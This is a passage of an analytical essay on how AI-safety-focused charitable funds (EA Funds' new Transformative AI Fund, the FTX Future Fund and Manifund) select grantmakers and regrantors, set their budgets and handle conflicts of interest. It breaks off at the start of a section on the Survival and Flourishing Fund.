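In 2023 EA Funds was legally part of a larger charity, Effective Ventures, but Zhang said it did its own hiring and set its own strategy. When EA Funds merged into CEA in July 2025, CEA took control of senior appointments. It advertised for a director of EA Funds and hired Watine, as it reported in *Building sustainable momentum*. He had spent 16 years in non-profits, most recently at Innovations for Poverty Action, which researches ways to reduce global poverty. The head of the new fund would report to him.

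By April 2026, EA Funds was looking for full-time leadership for the LTFF. CEA's advertisement, which the job site DailyRemote reposted, gave the new head broad authority to set the fund's strategy and scope, choose a new name and build a team. The head would make grants personally, especially at first, and recruit and manage other grantmakers as the fund grew. CEA expected AI to remain central, but wanted candidates' views on whether to fund work on other catastrophic risks and how to reach donors outside effective altruism.

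Applicants had to be very familiar with AI safety or other effects of advanced AI and committed to EA principles, but they did not need to know the EA community well. CEA counted investment, policy advice and research leadership as relevant experience alongside grantmaking, because people in those jobs also have to judge complex projects under uncertainty.

CEA appointed Lowe Lundin. He had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, led Meta Charity Funders and co-founded Impact Academy, according to EA Funds. Earlier he had worked on AI in venture capital and finance. He was new to the LTFF but already an experienced grantmaker with ties to effective altruism. CEA has not published how many people applied or how he first heard about the job, so it is hard to tell whether the public advertisement found someone a private search would have missed.

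The successor got a new name because Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing notice that an entirely new team using the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned. CEA's advertisement had mentioned that Giving What We Can, which advises donors, recommended the LTFF. That recommendation did not carry over to the new fund. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, the new fund has a different team, which the organisation has not yet evaluated.

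### The new fund's team

When the Transformative AI Fund launched in August 2026, Lundin was its only full-time grantmaker. Watine, the director of EA Funds, oversaw him, and Parikh became an adviser. EA Funds named no part-time managers in the announcement, although Watine had written in April that they would still be helpful. The fund decided not to support work on biosecurity or nuclear risk unless it involved AI, partly because the team had limited expertise in those fields.

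The fund was already looking for a second grantmaker. CEA's *Associate Program Officer, Transformative AI Fund* advertisement asked for deep knowledge of the field, initiative and good judgement under time pressure. The *Opportunities Board* on the effective altruism website gave the closing date as 3 September, and CEA hoped the person would start in November.

| | LTFF chair, 2023 | Head of the new fund, 2026 | Associate Program Officer, 2026 |
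|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | Project lead of EA Funds | Director of EA Funds | Head of the fund |
| Location | Bay Area strongly preferred; remote possible | Remote | Remote |
| Grantmaking experience | Helpful | Helpful | A bonus |
| Existing network | Helpful | Helpful | A main criterion; a junior hire may still be building one |
| US pay | $120,000 to $240,000 salary | $157,435 including pension; more at director level | $146,595 including pension; less for a junior hire |
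| Trial | Three months | One or two days | Possibly one or two days |

### What changes when a salaried head chooses the grantmakers

In 2021 a committee of four appointed the LTFF's managers, who then worked part-time as colleagues. Now CEA appoints the head, who recruits and manages the other grantmakers. The head's judgement therefore affects grants both directly and through the choice of staff. If Lundin undervalues a kind of project, he may also undervalue candidates who would have argued for it.

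The new structure does deal with a problem Bergal described. She had no formal authority over her part-time managers and could not count on them to work regular hours or meet deadlines. A head with full-time staff can assign work, see who is falling behind and replace someone who performs badly. Donors and applicants also know whom to hold responsible for delays.

In 2021, candidates needed a personal recommendation to receive the application form. Both 2026 searches were advertised publicly, so people without a recommendation could apply. Candidates did a test task before their first interview, and CEA planned to check references only near the end, so unknown candidates could show good judgement before anyone asked who knew them. But CEA also wanted the new grantmaker to be well connected in AI safety, which could still put outsiders at a disadvantage.

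A full salary also attracts different people. A researcher willing to spend five hours a week on grants may not want to give up research, while someone who wants a career in grantmaking could hardly live on a few hours' pay. Part-time hours were also cheaper. At the $40 an hour that managers could claim in 2021, the $146,595 package for an Associate Program Officer would buy about 3,665 hours, enough for seven people to work ten hours a week all year. But the LTFF could not find enough suitable people willing to work those hours.

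Full-time staff may also find it harder to disagree with the head, because they depend on the head for assignments and probably for promotion. A part-time manager with another job risks little by opposing the chair. CEA could reduce employees' dependence on the head by giving someone outside the fund a say in hiring and performance reviews. In its published hiring plan for the new grantmaker, CEA lists the selection stages but does not say who will make the final choice.

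## How the FTX Future Fund picked regrantors and set their budgets

In spring 2022 the FTX Future Fund appointed more than 100 regrantors within about six weeks, whereas EA Funds had appointed its managers a few at a time. The Future Fund's staff invited the first group, took in others through a public form and referrals, and made part of the selection at random. Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more regrantors near the bottom of the range. By mid-June more than half of the regrantors had not made any grants.

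The FTX Future Fund started with a team of four: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead was the chief executive and had earlier managed EA Funds' long-term fund. The team planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle spend up to $1 billion, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. Some people wondered how such a small staff could handle so much money. Beckstead (2022) answered in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that the fund relied heavily on its regrantors and on more than a dozen outside advisers.

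### From an invited pilot to more than 100 regrantors

The staff designed the core of the programme in early January 2022 and launched it fully in early April. Beckstead wrote that the staff spent much of the time between talking to people with a stake in it and looking for ways to reduce the harm it could do. They wrote detailed guidance for regrantors, changed the pay scheme, set up a screening system and decided to try the programme with a small group first.

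That pilot began in late February. According to the launch post of 28 February, the fund had invited 21 people. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) counted 20 people in the pilot. The staff did not explain the difference, though one person may have declined or dropped out. They also did not explain how they had picked the group, but they sent the invitations before announcing any public way to apply, so the first regrantors probably came from their own contacts.

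The public could apply from the day of the launch. The launch post, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022), asked candidates to recommend at least one grant and then fill in a brief form expressing interest. Readers could also refer someone else through a separate form. The staff considered names as they arrived and set no deadline, though Aschenbrenner (username "leopold") told a reader that the staff hoped to invite more regrantors by about the end of March.

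The recommended grant worked as a small work test. Future Fund regrantors had to find projects, so it made sense to test whether candidates could find one. EA Funds, by contrast, had given slightly more weight to how candidates evaluated grants than to their ideas for new projects. The requirement also discouraged people who wanted a budget but had no grants in mind, and it gave the staff a grant idea even if they turned the candidate down.

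One recommendation is weak evidence of how well a candidate would choose later grants, because it is probably the best idea they already had. Someone might know one brilliant researcher who needs $50,000 and then struggle to find a second. The staff did not publish how they judged the recommendations, or whether they also interviewed candidates or checked references.

In early April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors. The fund also appointed grant recommenders, who had no budget but could submit proposals through a short form and receive some deference. Beckstead and colleagues put the number of recommenders at more than 50 in one part of the June update and more than 60 in another.

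The Future Fund's staff did not say how many people came through each route. By June they had closed the public forms for recommending a grant and for expressing interest, which appear to be the two that prospective regrantors had used. They said the forms had given them less useful information than they had hoped. That comment was about the forms as a source of ideas, so it does not show whether the regrantors who applied publicly were worse than those the staff invited.

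The fund's other public search gives some idea of whom an open form might have reached. For three weeks after the launch, anyone could apply for a grant, and the fund received more than 1,700 applications. The staff had hoped to attract founders they did not know, but most of the applications that interested them came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas. A reader who posted as Locke_USA objected that three weeks might be too short for outsiders with full-time jobs to develop a good proposal. Another reader, Minh Nguyen, did not hear of the fund until mid-April, despite having connections to both effective altruism and cryptocurrency.

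Both objections also apply to the search for regrantors. An outsider had about a month to discover the programme and find a project worth recommending. By the time Nguyen heard of the fund, the main group of regrantors had already started. A short public search mostly reaches people who follow the right websites, even if anyone can fill in the form.

### What the staff were looking for

The fund's staff wanted people with great grant ideas that the staff would probably miss. They thought a good regrantor would know one of the fund's areas, judge people and projects well, have a diverse network and take the initiative. They also wanted people who would experiment and teach the fund about unfamiliar fields or new ways of making grants. They expected the best grants to involve helping a project start or finding someone new, so they did not want regrantors who would wait for proposals.

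The Future Fund leaned towards people who did not already have easy access to funds and people who would learn a lot from the work. It warned that the list would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and that many of the effective altruists it most admired would receive no budget. One reason for these choices was counterfactual impact.

Such people tend to have short records as grantmakers, so the staff had to infer their judgement from other work or from the opinion of someone who knew them. Choosing people partly for what they would learn also means accepting some weaker grants at first, in the hope of having better grantmakers later. The fund may have thought this worthwhile, since one of its stated aims was to find people who could become strong grantmakers.

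The staff regarded regrantors' personal connections as an asset. An anonymous donor asked whether the screening for conflicts of interest would stop regrantors from funding people they knew, and said such a rule would have blocked several of the donor's own most promising grants. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could make these grants, since a diverse network was part of what made them effective. They had to disclose any conflict of interest, and the fund might refuse the grant because of it.

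The same donor was unsure whether they were ready to direct $250,000 or more a year and wondered whether to wait a few years. Aschenbrenner told them they were welcome to apply now. The donor already had their own money to give, so people with funds could be considered despite the preference for those without.

### Leaving part of the choice to chance

The staff decided partly at random who took part in the different versions of the programme. They did this to try several versions, including one with budgets and one without, and, in Beckstead's words, to "increase fairness and decrease expressive stakes". The expressive stakes of a decision are what it seems to imply about the people it affects. Someone passed over for a budget may conclude that the staff think little of their judgement, and people who know them may conclude the same.

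Suppose the staff have 150 suitable candidates and want to make 100 of them regrantors and 50 of them grant recommenders. If they draw lots instead of ranking the candidates, the 50 recommenders don't learn that the staff rated them below the others. But the staff also can't use what they know about who is better. That matters little if they can barely tell the candidates apart, but a lottery among all 150 could leave the best person without a budget. The staff could instead appoint the clearest cases directly and draw lots for the rest. The words "in part" might describe something like this, but the staff did not elaborate.

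The Future Fund's staff did not publish who was in the draw or what the odds were. The draw may have decided only whether someone received a budget or became a grant recommender, or it may also have decided who was left out altogether. The staff also did not say whether it affected the size of budgets. A reader, Parker Whitfill, had suggested comparing the two groups as an experiment, but outsiders could not do so without these details.

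The lack of detail also weakens the fairness argument for the lottery. A lottery can spare applicants' feelings only if they know about it, and the launch post had not mentioned one. Unless the staff told candidates privately, someone who applied in March and heard nothing could not tell whether they had lost the draw or not qualified for it. In June, the staff nevertheless reported less interpersonal drama over appointments and budgets than they had expected, and gave some of the credit to randomisation and to their guidance on how regrantors should communicate.

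### How much each regrantor could direct

At launch, the staff expected to give most regrantors between $250,000 and a few million dollars. By June, the smallest budgets were $100,000. The staff did not explain the change, but a lower minimum would have made it easier to include more people whose judgement they had not yet seen. They published no formula for setting budgets and no explanation of why one person received ten times as much as another.

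The fund set aside more than $100 million for regrantors and grant recommenders together. An equal split of $100 million among 100 regrantors would give each $1 million, but the actual budgets varied widely, and some of the money may have been held back for later. If, for example, 80 regrantors had $250,000 each and 20 had $4 million each, the 20 would control $80 million of the $100 million. In a programme like this, deciding who gets a large budget matters more than deciding who becomes a regrantor.

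Each budget expired after six months, and the main group's trial was to run from April until the end of September. The deadline meant the fund didn't have to hold unused money indefinitely, but it also gave regrantors a reason to spend before their budgets expired.

Regrantors were paid for volume as well as quality, which added to that pressure. Part of their pay depended on whether the Future Fund later funded a project they had helped start. This gave them a reason to care about what happened after the first payment. It also rewarded them for choosing projects the staff would come to like, which partly conflicts with the aim of finding grants the staff would overlook. The staff did not publish the rates or say how much each part counted.

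The staff also gave a regrantor more money when they were ready to see more of what that person had been doing. By June, some very active regrantors had spent their whole budgets, made grants the staff considered good, and received more. The fund could therefore give an unproven person a small budget and look at their first grants before deciding whether to increase it. But within a few months, the staff could judge only whether a grant looked sensible, because most of the projects had hardly begun. They thought it was too early to tell how the new projects would turn out.

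### Who used the money

By mid-June, about ten weeks into the six months of the full programme, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, less than a third of the money set aside.

| Size of grant | Number | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million |
| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million |

The 11 largest grants made up nearly three quarters of the total. If each came from a single regrantor, at most 11 people, or about a tenth of those appointed, directed most of the money spent so far. The largest grant the staff named was $5 million for Ought, an organisation building a research assistant based on a language model. They did not say whether it came from one exceptionally large budget, a top-up or several regrantors acting together.

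More than half of the regrantors had made no grants after ten weeks, even though they had been promised pay for volume. This suggests that the staff, who had looked for people with initiative and ideas of their own, could not reliably tell in advance who would be active. Inactive regrantors were not necessarily bad choices, though. Ten weeks is a short time to find a new project part-time, and some may have sensibly rejected several projects, been busy with their main jobs or still been discussing their first grant.

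The staff had the records to compare how active pilot members and public applicants were as regrantors, but did not publish a comparison. Pilot members had been able to make grants since late February, and public applicants had already named a project they wanted to fund. If the public applicants had been much more active, that would have been a good argument for asking every candidate to propose a grant.

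The Future Fund lost very little when a regrantor was inactive, because it still had the money when the budget expired. At EA Funds, a manager who did no work left colleagues with more applications to read. The Future Fund could so appoint many people and find out afterwards which of them would make grants. This works best when first budgets are small. If the fund had started 100 people on $100,000 each, it would have given them $10 million to grant and kept $90 million for those whose first grants looked good. But a regrantor who found a $1 million project in the first week would have had to ask the staff for most of the money, and so lost some of the independence the programme was meant to provide.

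Large starting budgets are riskier because the staff commit more money based on a first impression. With so much of the spending in 11 grants, a few such decisions could largely determine whether the programme did well. The figures measure only how much people spent. A regrantor who gave three students $10,000 each may have done more good than one who quickly granted $2 million, so the staff needed to review the grants as well as count them.

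### The unpublished list

Brian Tan asked when the fund would name its first regrantors. Aschenbrenner answered in March that the staff did not plan to publish the list for now, and gave no reason. After the June update, another reader asked whether they could look up regrantors by subject. Other readers then suggested reasons the fund might want to keep the names private.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that people seeking grants would overwhelm anyone on a public list. Ryan Carey thought a list would make the system easy to exploit, because an applicant with a harmful project could ask one regrantor after another until one said yes. A reader named Gavin worried about the effect on friendships, since a regrantor would have to wonder whether each new acquaintance wanted money. He said a former grantmaker had told him that flattery was part of why they left.

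Gavin also thought that secrecy could encourage nepotism and make regrantors less accountable, though he considered these risks smaller. He suggested that regrantors publish anonymous posts about what they wanted to fund, each with a form attached, so that strangers could contact them without learning who they were. The general call for applications had closed, so applicants had to already know a regrantor or be noticed by one.

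Because the regrantors' names were secret, outsiders also could not check whether the staff had kept their promise to look beyond the best-known effective altruists, or whether most regrantors were friends of the four people who ran the fund. The fund published many of the grants, but outsiders could learn little from a list of recipients about how the staff chose the regrantors. Manifund, which credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, names the regrantor behind every grant.

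### How the programme ended

The staff planned to run the trial until October and then systematically review the programme and the quality of its grants. In June they guessed that it should probably continue in some form. On 18 October a reader named Carson Jones asked below the launch post whether the programme had finished and whether regrantors could still make grants, but nobody appears to have replied there.

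The Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The collapse left some university researchers without promised money, while other recipients tried to return theirs before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023).

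The fund's staff do not seem to have published the promised review. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* page cites only two accounts by them, the June update and the resignation letter. They may have begun a review in the six weeks between the end of the trial and their resignation, but their last published figures on how regrantors used their budgets are from mid-June. There are no published figures for the final three and a half months of the trial, when slower regrantors might have made their first grants and others might have hurried to spend what was left.

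## How Manifund picks regrantors and sets their budgets

Manifund revived regranting in the summer of 2023, less than a year after the Future Fund collapsed, with 14 regrantors and about $2 million. Unlike the Future Fund, it publishes its regrantors' names and lets donors choose some of them. From the start it had more good candidates than money. It has mostly looked for people without other funds to give away, though by 2026 it was openly inviting professional grantmakers too. As of November 2026, it had not named that year's cohort.

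### The first 14 regrantors

An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million for the first round, and EA funders added smaller sums. The donor nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, and Manifund's team nominated those with $50,000 budgets. Manifund did not say in its launch post how many people were in each group. If those were the only two budget sizes, the donor could have nominated about four people at most, because four budgets of $400,000 and ten of $50,000 already come to $2.1 million. Those four would have controlled roughly three quarters of the money.

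Neither the donor nor the team explained the individual choices. One regrantor guessed that they were chosen for their forecasting on Manifold, the prediction market Chen had founded. One reader defended the team, saying that anyone starting a project recruits from their own contacts and that a blinded application process would have had drawbacks too. When other readers complained that the group was too concentrated in the United States, the team agreed and asked for suggestions.

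Anyone could also apply to be a regrantor. Manifund planned to give some applicants a budget and others only a profile on its site. Those with only a profile would be able to regrant only what donors gave them, much like the junior funds that CEA considered in 2018.

A week after the launch, Manifund had received 15 applications, taken on two people and shortlisted four more. It was thinking about raising more money to give the others budgets. In its *OpenPhil Grant Application*, Manifund asked Open Philanthropy for money to expand the programme, and said it had a waiting list of qualified regrantors and received about one strong application a week.

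Vollmer had feared that a public form at EA Funds would waste hundreds of hours. Manifund managed an open form with only two staff, one of whom spent part of his time on Manifold, and they appointed or shortlisted six people in the first week. Most of the applicants probably already had some connection to effective altruism, because Manifund had advertised on the movement's own forum, so its experience doesn't show how well complete outsiders would do.

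### The budgets for Chen and his wife

Chen gave one of the $50,000 budgets to himself and another to his wife, Rachel Weinberg. The anonymous commenter who objected asked whether Manifund was simply choosing people it knew and liked. Another reader, Elizabeth, thought the comment was needlessly harsh but the question was good, and Chen's answer did not fully satisfy her.

Weinberg supported Chen's argument that they needed to use the site themselves. She said making grants had led her to change the questions regrantors answer when they explain a grant, how the site displays projects short of money, and how applicants state how much they need. She had at first told Chen she did not want the budget, and she agreed that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker.

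Several readers agreed that she should test the site but not that she needed $50,000 to do it. One proposed $10,000, with each grant a fifth of the size, and said that writing good code was no reason to let someone hand out the larger sum. This reader thought imaginary money might also work. Another, who had made grants before, disagreed because applicants would know they were doing the tester a favour and would behave differently, but had some sympathy for a budget of $5,000 or $10,000.

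Chen replied that $10,000 would amount to a single grant, since it covers one or two months of a person's salary. His own later record suggests that a tester could make several grants with that amount. In the programme's 2025 cycle he made about 30 grants, and all but three were for $5,000 or less, according to Manifund's public list. Many of these added small amounts to projects that other people were also funding, which is an easier decision than funding a project alone.

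Elizabeth thought the main donor was the person with standing to object, and Chen had told that donor in advance. Another reader saw no problem if the donors already thought of Chen and Weinberg as grantmakers. Prior notice addresses much of the concern about misuse of a donor's money, but it is weaker than a nomination because a donor who doesn't object to someone may not have judged them a good choice. Chen had consulted the charity's board of advisers about hiring Weinberg, but he did not say whether the board had also considered her budget.

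His other defence was that the programme existed partly to let newcomers build a record while the stakes were small. Manifund did not require experience and might prefer people without much of it, since senior grantmakers can usually find money elsewhere. This is a good reason to appoint newcomers, but it does not justify choosing the founder's spouse over other newcomers.

Weinberg argued that her budget would otherwise have stayed in a bank account. That may have been true when she received it, but within a week of the launch Manifund had shortlisted people it could not yet afford to sponsor. If she and Chen had taken $10,000 each, the remaining $80,000 would have paid for another $50,000 budget.

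Manifund still thinks well of Weinberg's grants, which included early support for the research group Timaeus. When its staff named her in 2026 as someone they would like to have back, they said she was married to Chen.

### What Manifund looked for in 2025

Manifund announced its next named group, starting with ten regrantors, on 22 April 2025. In the announcement, it listed four things it looks for when deciding whom to invite.

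Manifund's staff prioritise good taste in projects and people. They compare regranting with hiring and with angel investing, in which individuals put small sums into very young companies. All three require recognising talent before the results are in, so Manifund looks for people who have already been "early and right". A candidate who has never given money away can show this only indirectly, for example through the people they have hired or mentored.

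Manifund also treats a budget as something like a reward for good past work. It compares this to founders who sell their company and then invest in the next generation of start-ups. But an excellent researcher may not be good at spotting other excellent researchers, so choosing regrantors for their achievements may lead to different people than choosing them for their ability to spot talent.

Capacity means having the time to look for grants, not just react to requests. A regrantor should be willing to research possible recipients, approach them, and offer advice after funding them. Ideally, Manifund wants regrantors to spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. It also helps if a candidate's ordinary work produces leads, as managers' work does more often than researchers'.

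The third criterion depends on who else is in the group. Manifund wants regrantors who together cover several places, such as the Bay Area, Washington, London and China, and several fields, from technical research to policy. It also considers how well the group covers different kinds of organisation and the rival AI companies. A strong candidate may therefore add little if similar people already have budgets.

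Finally, a regrantor should not already have easy access to funding. Manifund mostly does not invite existing grantmakers because, like the Future Fund, it wants to have counterfactual impact.

Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and runs its own funds. Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, and O'Gara might want to support something it would not publicly endorse. A personal budget would let him make small, quick or unusual grants that Longview would not. Manifund's staff also thought people might get better at grantmaking with practice, in which case experienced grantmakers would use a budget better.

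These are sensible reasons, but they would also apply to professional grantmakers at many large foundations. They also fit poorly with what Chen said in 2023, when he gave experience as a possible reason to prefer someone else. O'Gara's case provides no evidence either way, because none of the 146 grants Manifund lists for the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, are by him. He may have given up the budget or found nothing he wanted to fund, but Manifund does not appear to have explained why.

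### When the criteria conflict

Candidates with excellent connections are often short of time. The head of a growing research group, for example, meets many promising people but also has to manage staff and raise money. Manifund's preference for managers over researchers makes this problem more likely, because managers find leads through meetings that take up much of their week.

The 2025 cycle shows how hard it is to predict which regrantors will find the time to make grants. Two more of the first ten, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu, have no grants on the list. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, had wanted to support individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. By December 2025 he still had about half his money. He gave roughly half of what remained to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs websites and a conference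 venue, and noted that this was not the kind of project he had meant to fund. He thought the grant was worthwhile, and it may have been, but Lightcone was already well known, so he did not need the special knowledge for which Manifund chooses regrantors.

Selecting for taste can conflict with the preference for people without money, because someone who is repeatedly early and right tends to attract donors or a job at a foundation, and then no longer meets the fourth criterion. Manifund would lose the regrantors it had most reason to trust if it always replaced such people with newcomers, but newcomers would have little chance to build a record if it always kept them.

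Manifund's staff can more easily judge the taste of someone whose projects and colleagues they know, but that person will tend to know the same projects they do, and so find fewer new ones. For a candidate in an unfamiliar country or field, staff may have to rely on one or two references. A small first budget limits how much money a bad choice can waste, but does not help them decide which unfamiliar candidate to try.

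Jesse Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written soon after he joined Manifund's staff, described a kind of candidate who avoids some of these conflicts. Donors can already see that a well-known researcher does good work and could fund that work directly, but they lack the researcher's private knowledge of other people. Hubinger, for example, could tell which of the researchers he had mentored deserved support. Mentors like him learn about possible recipients through work they would do anyway, so they need less extra time to find grants.

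Even so, a regrantor who funds close colleagues may have a conflict of interest. An early version of Manifund's rules let regrantors fund their own projects, subject to extra scrutiny. By March 2025, Manifund allowed this only in certain circumstances and generally stopped regrantors from paying their own salaries. The stricter rule makes it safer to appoint founders, who usually have an organisation that needs money.

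By 2026 the staff had relaxed two of the criteria. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* lists taste, dealflow and "hustle" (energy in creating opportunities and following them up), and says regrantors should have at least one of these, preferably more. The staff still hoped for five hours a month, but said that quite busy people could be great regrantors if good opportunities reached them through work. They also planned to invite grantmakers from Longview, Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund had made an exception for O'Gara in 2025 and was now applying the same reasoning to professional grantmakers in general.

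The staff still leaned towards people who seemed less likely to have other good ways to make grants, and mostly avoided picking evaluators at Lightcone Commons. Only Oliver Habryka and Richard Ngo were on both lists.

### Budgets and top-ups from 2023 to 2025

Manifund began changing budgets within about a month of the 2023 launch, when it gave Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, then an investor, another $50,000 each, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. The staff praised the grants the two had initiated, their outreach to promising people, and their reviews of applications from the public. None of the projects could have produced much in a month, so Manifund was rewarding activity and grants that looked good to its staff. In the same weeks Ryan Kidd, co-director of the training programme MATS, joined as a regrantor, and another regrantor withdrew.

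The staff told Open Philanthropy that top-ups give regrantors a reason to choose well, shift money towards those who have done so, and make the size of a budget a public measure of someone's record. That measure depends on how Manifund assesses grants. If the staff overrate a regrantor, a large budget makes that person's record look better than it is. The staff wanted to hire a full-time grantmaker whose duties would include assessing regrantors, but in November 2026 Manifund still had only about two full-time staff.

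Little information is available about 2024. Manifund says it has run the programme every year since 2023, but it does not seem to have announced a 2024 cohort with a list of budgets. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a single grant of $190,000 in January 2024, so his budget must have been far above $50,000. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also made a grant that year, and in August a recipient was still receiving money from Hubinger or Joel Becker, another early regrantor. Manifund may have let people from the first round continue and added others over time.

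Manifund planned to give every regrantor at least $100,000 in 2025, twice the smallest budget of 2023. It had raised $2.25 million when it announced the first ten regrantors, and later reported a budget of $2.1 million for the cycle. The difference is close to the 5 per cent that Manifund asks large donors to contribute to its running costs, though the staff have not said that this is the reason. Thirteen regrantors eventually gave away about $2 million.

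| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, with $2 million | 2026, with $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 14 at launch | 10 at launch, later 13 | 10 to 15 | 35 |
| Starting budget | $50,000 to $400,000 | $100,000 or more | $100,000 | $200,000 for 15; $50,000 for 20 |
| Money for the programme | About $2 million | $2.1 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Status | Completed | $2 million granted by June 2026 | Proposed | Proposed |

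The money was spread unevenly, even though regrantors had the same minimum budget. The grants on Manifund's list add up to about $450,000 for Nanda and $350,000 for Becker, together two fifths of the total. Thomas Larsen, Lauren Mangla and Alexandra Bates each directed about $100,000, which is consistent with spending the minimum budget and receiving no top-up. Manifund has not published how much each person could spend, so it is unclear whether Nanda and Becker started with more, received top-ups or had donors who favoured them.

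### The plans for 2026

Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million for 2026. With $2 million, it could again appoint 10 to 15 regrantors with starting budgets of $100,000 each. That would leave $500,000 to $1 million for staff to give to regrantors who made exciting grants.

Manifund hoped to raise $5 million. It planned to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and start 20 more people with $50,000 each, for a total of $4 million. If donors paid the 5 per cent contribution to running costs out of the $5 million, Manifund would have $750,000 for top-ups, enough to raise five of the 20 smaller budgets to $200,000. If donors paid the 5 per cent on top, it would have $1 million, enough to raise six, with $100,000 left over.

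The larger plan would let Manifund try many more newcomers, but it would also commit more of the money in advance. The 15 proven regrantors would receive three quarters of the starting budgets, and the staff would hold back at most a fifth of the $5 million. Giving proven regrantors this much is reasonable if past grants are a good guide to future ones. Manifund would also have to count a large share of its past regrantors as proven, since only 22 people had made grants through the programme by mid-2026.

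In a follow-up post, the staff changed how they would use $2 million. They named 34 people they would like to appoint and said they would love to give each $50,000. If everyone accepted, this would cost $1.7 million and leave $300,000 for top-ups. Compared with the earlier plan, more people would get a chance, but each would get less money, and the staff could reward fewer of those who did well. The staff stressed that this was a wish list. Many had said yes, but others had not yet said whether they were interested.

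At least 15 of the 34 people on the list had been Manifund regrantors before, and the staff said they wanted budgets to depend more on how good a regrantor's past decisions had been. They put only one person, a college student on leave, in the category for people with interesting networks, and admitted they could use more. They named five people in policy and advocacy because past regrantors had mostly funded technical work. A separate category covered people with unusual views about AI, and the staff did not think that being controversial should rule anyone out.

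### How donors choose regrantors

Donors can give to the programme as a whole and let Manifund divide the money, add to the budgets of regrantors they trust, or nominate someone new. In 2023 Manifund invited people who wanted to direct at least $100,000 that year to designate their own regrantors. By March 2025 it was offering to help donors do this if they gave about $50,000 or more.

A donor's nomination can bring in someone Manifund's staff would not have found. It can also bypass the criteria, since a donor may care more about shared values than about time or wider coverage of the field. In 2023 Manifund promised to check that these regrantors' grants fitted its charitable mission, but that check does not assess the regrantors' judgement. Manifund has not said whether it would turn down a nominee its staff considered a poor choice.

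Manifund mainly recommends regranting to donors who worry about AI but do not know the field well. These donors stand to gain the most from delegating, though they are poorly placed to judge whom to trust. They may pick the most famous name, and famous people are often the busiest and least in need of another budget. Manifund publishes an explanation with every grant, so donors can read a regrantor's past reasoning before adding money. But new regrantors have no such record, so donors who rely on it will tend to favour people who already have budgets.

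### Regrantors who bring their own money

Manifund's staff say many of their best regrantors have worked at AI companies. These regrantors had good taste but little money they could readily spend, and the staff expected that to change as wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI became available to give away. So in 2026 the staff planned to ask AI company employees to fund part of their own regranting budgets. Manifund had tried a similar arrangement with Leo Gao's small-grants programme, and wanted to offer it to investors too.

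Manifund could use the savings to add regrantors. The 2026 wish list included six employees of AI companies in a separate category. If each paid half of a $50,000 budget, Manifund would save $150,000, enough for three more regrantors with $50,000 budgets. Independent researchers or students could take those places without paying anything.

But the change could make personal wealth part of the selection. If Manifund had to choose between two equally good candidates and only one could contribute $25,000, that candidate would cost it half as much. Staff at AI companies might then fill a growing share of the places, even though Manifund wants regrantors from many kinds of organisation. Manifund could guard against this by choosing people first and discussing money afterwards. It has not published how much it would ask anyone to contribute, or whether it would still appoint a good candidate who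 refused.

Manifund also offers a fully self-funded version, open to people with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026. They tell the staff what they want to support and roughly how much they plan to give. Manifund then handles the contracts and payments, which makes it easier to fund individuals and young projects that are not registered charities. Many donors could not easily make such grants alone because they keep their charitable money in special accounts that normally pay only established charities.

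In this version, regrantors give away their own money, so Manifund does not have to decide whether to trust them with someone else's $50,000. It says only that it is especially keen to hear from people with contacts or leads that other funders miss. Manifund also has less influence afterwards. Its staff can still veto individual grants, but withholding a top-up from a regrantor whose grants disappoint them matters little when that person is spending their own savings.

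### The missing 2026 cohort

Manifund was late in assembling its 2026 regrantors. Its fundraising appeal mentions a grant to the research organisation Resolution that Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026, so staff were still asking for money more than two months later in the year than when they had named the 2025 regrantors. As of 1 November 2026, Manifund does not appear to have announced the 2026 regrantors or how much it had raised for them.

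Donors gave $7.05 million through Manifund in the first ten months of the year, counting every kind of donation. That total probably includes $2.77 million from the account of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a separate grantmaker that uses the site to make payments. Some of the rest came from regrantors spending their 2025 budgets.

Abramovitch, a regrantor who received one of the first top-ups in 2023, has led the Falcon Fund since April 2026. The fund is a call for proposals on Manifund with $500,000 to give. Anyone can apply, and he aims to decide within about a week.

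## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund invites recommenders and weighs their views

SFF commits to less than Manifund when it invites someone, because its recommenders receive no budget of their own. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main funder, chose the recommenders partly at random. Since 2024 half of the recommenders have served on tracks devoted to freedom or fairness, and before the 2026 rounds SFF publicly asked for names of possible recommenders. Tallinn or SFF's advisers pick a separate group of about 40 people, who largely control which applications the recommenders consider.

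### How Tallinn chose the group in 2021

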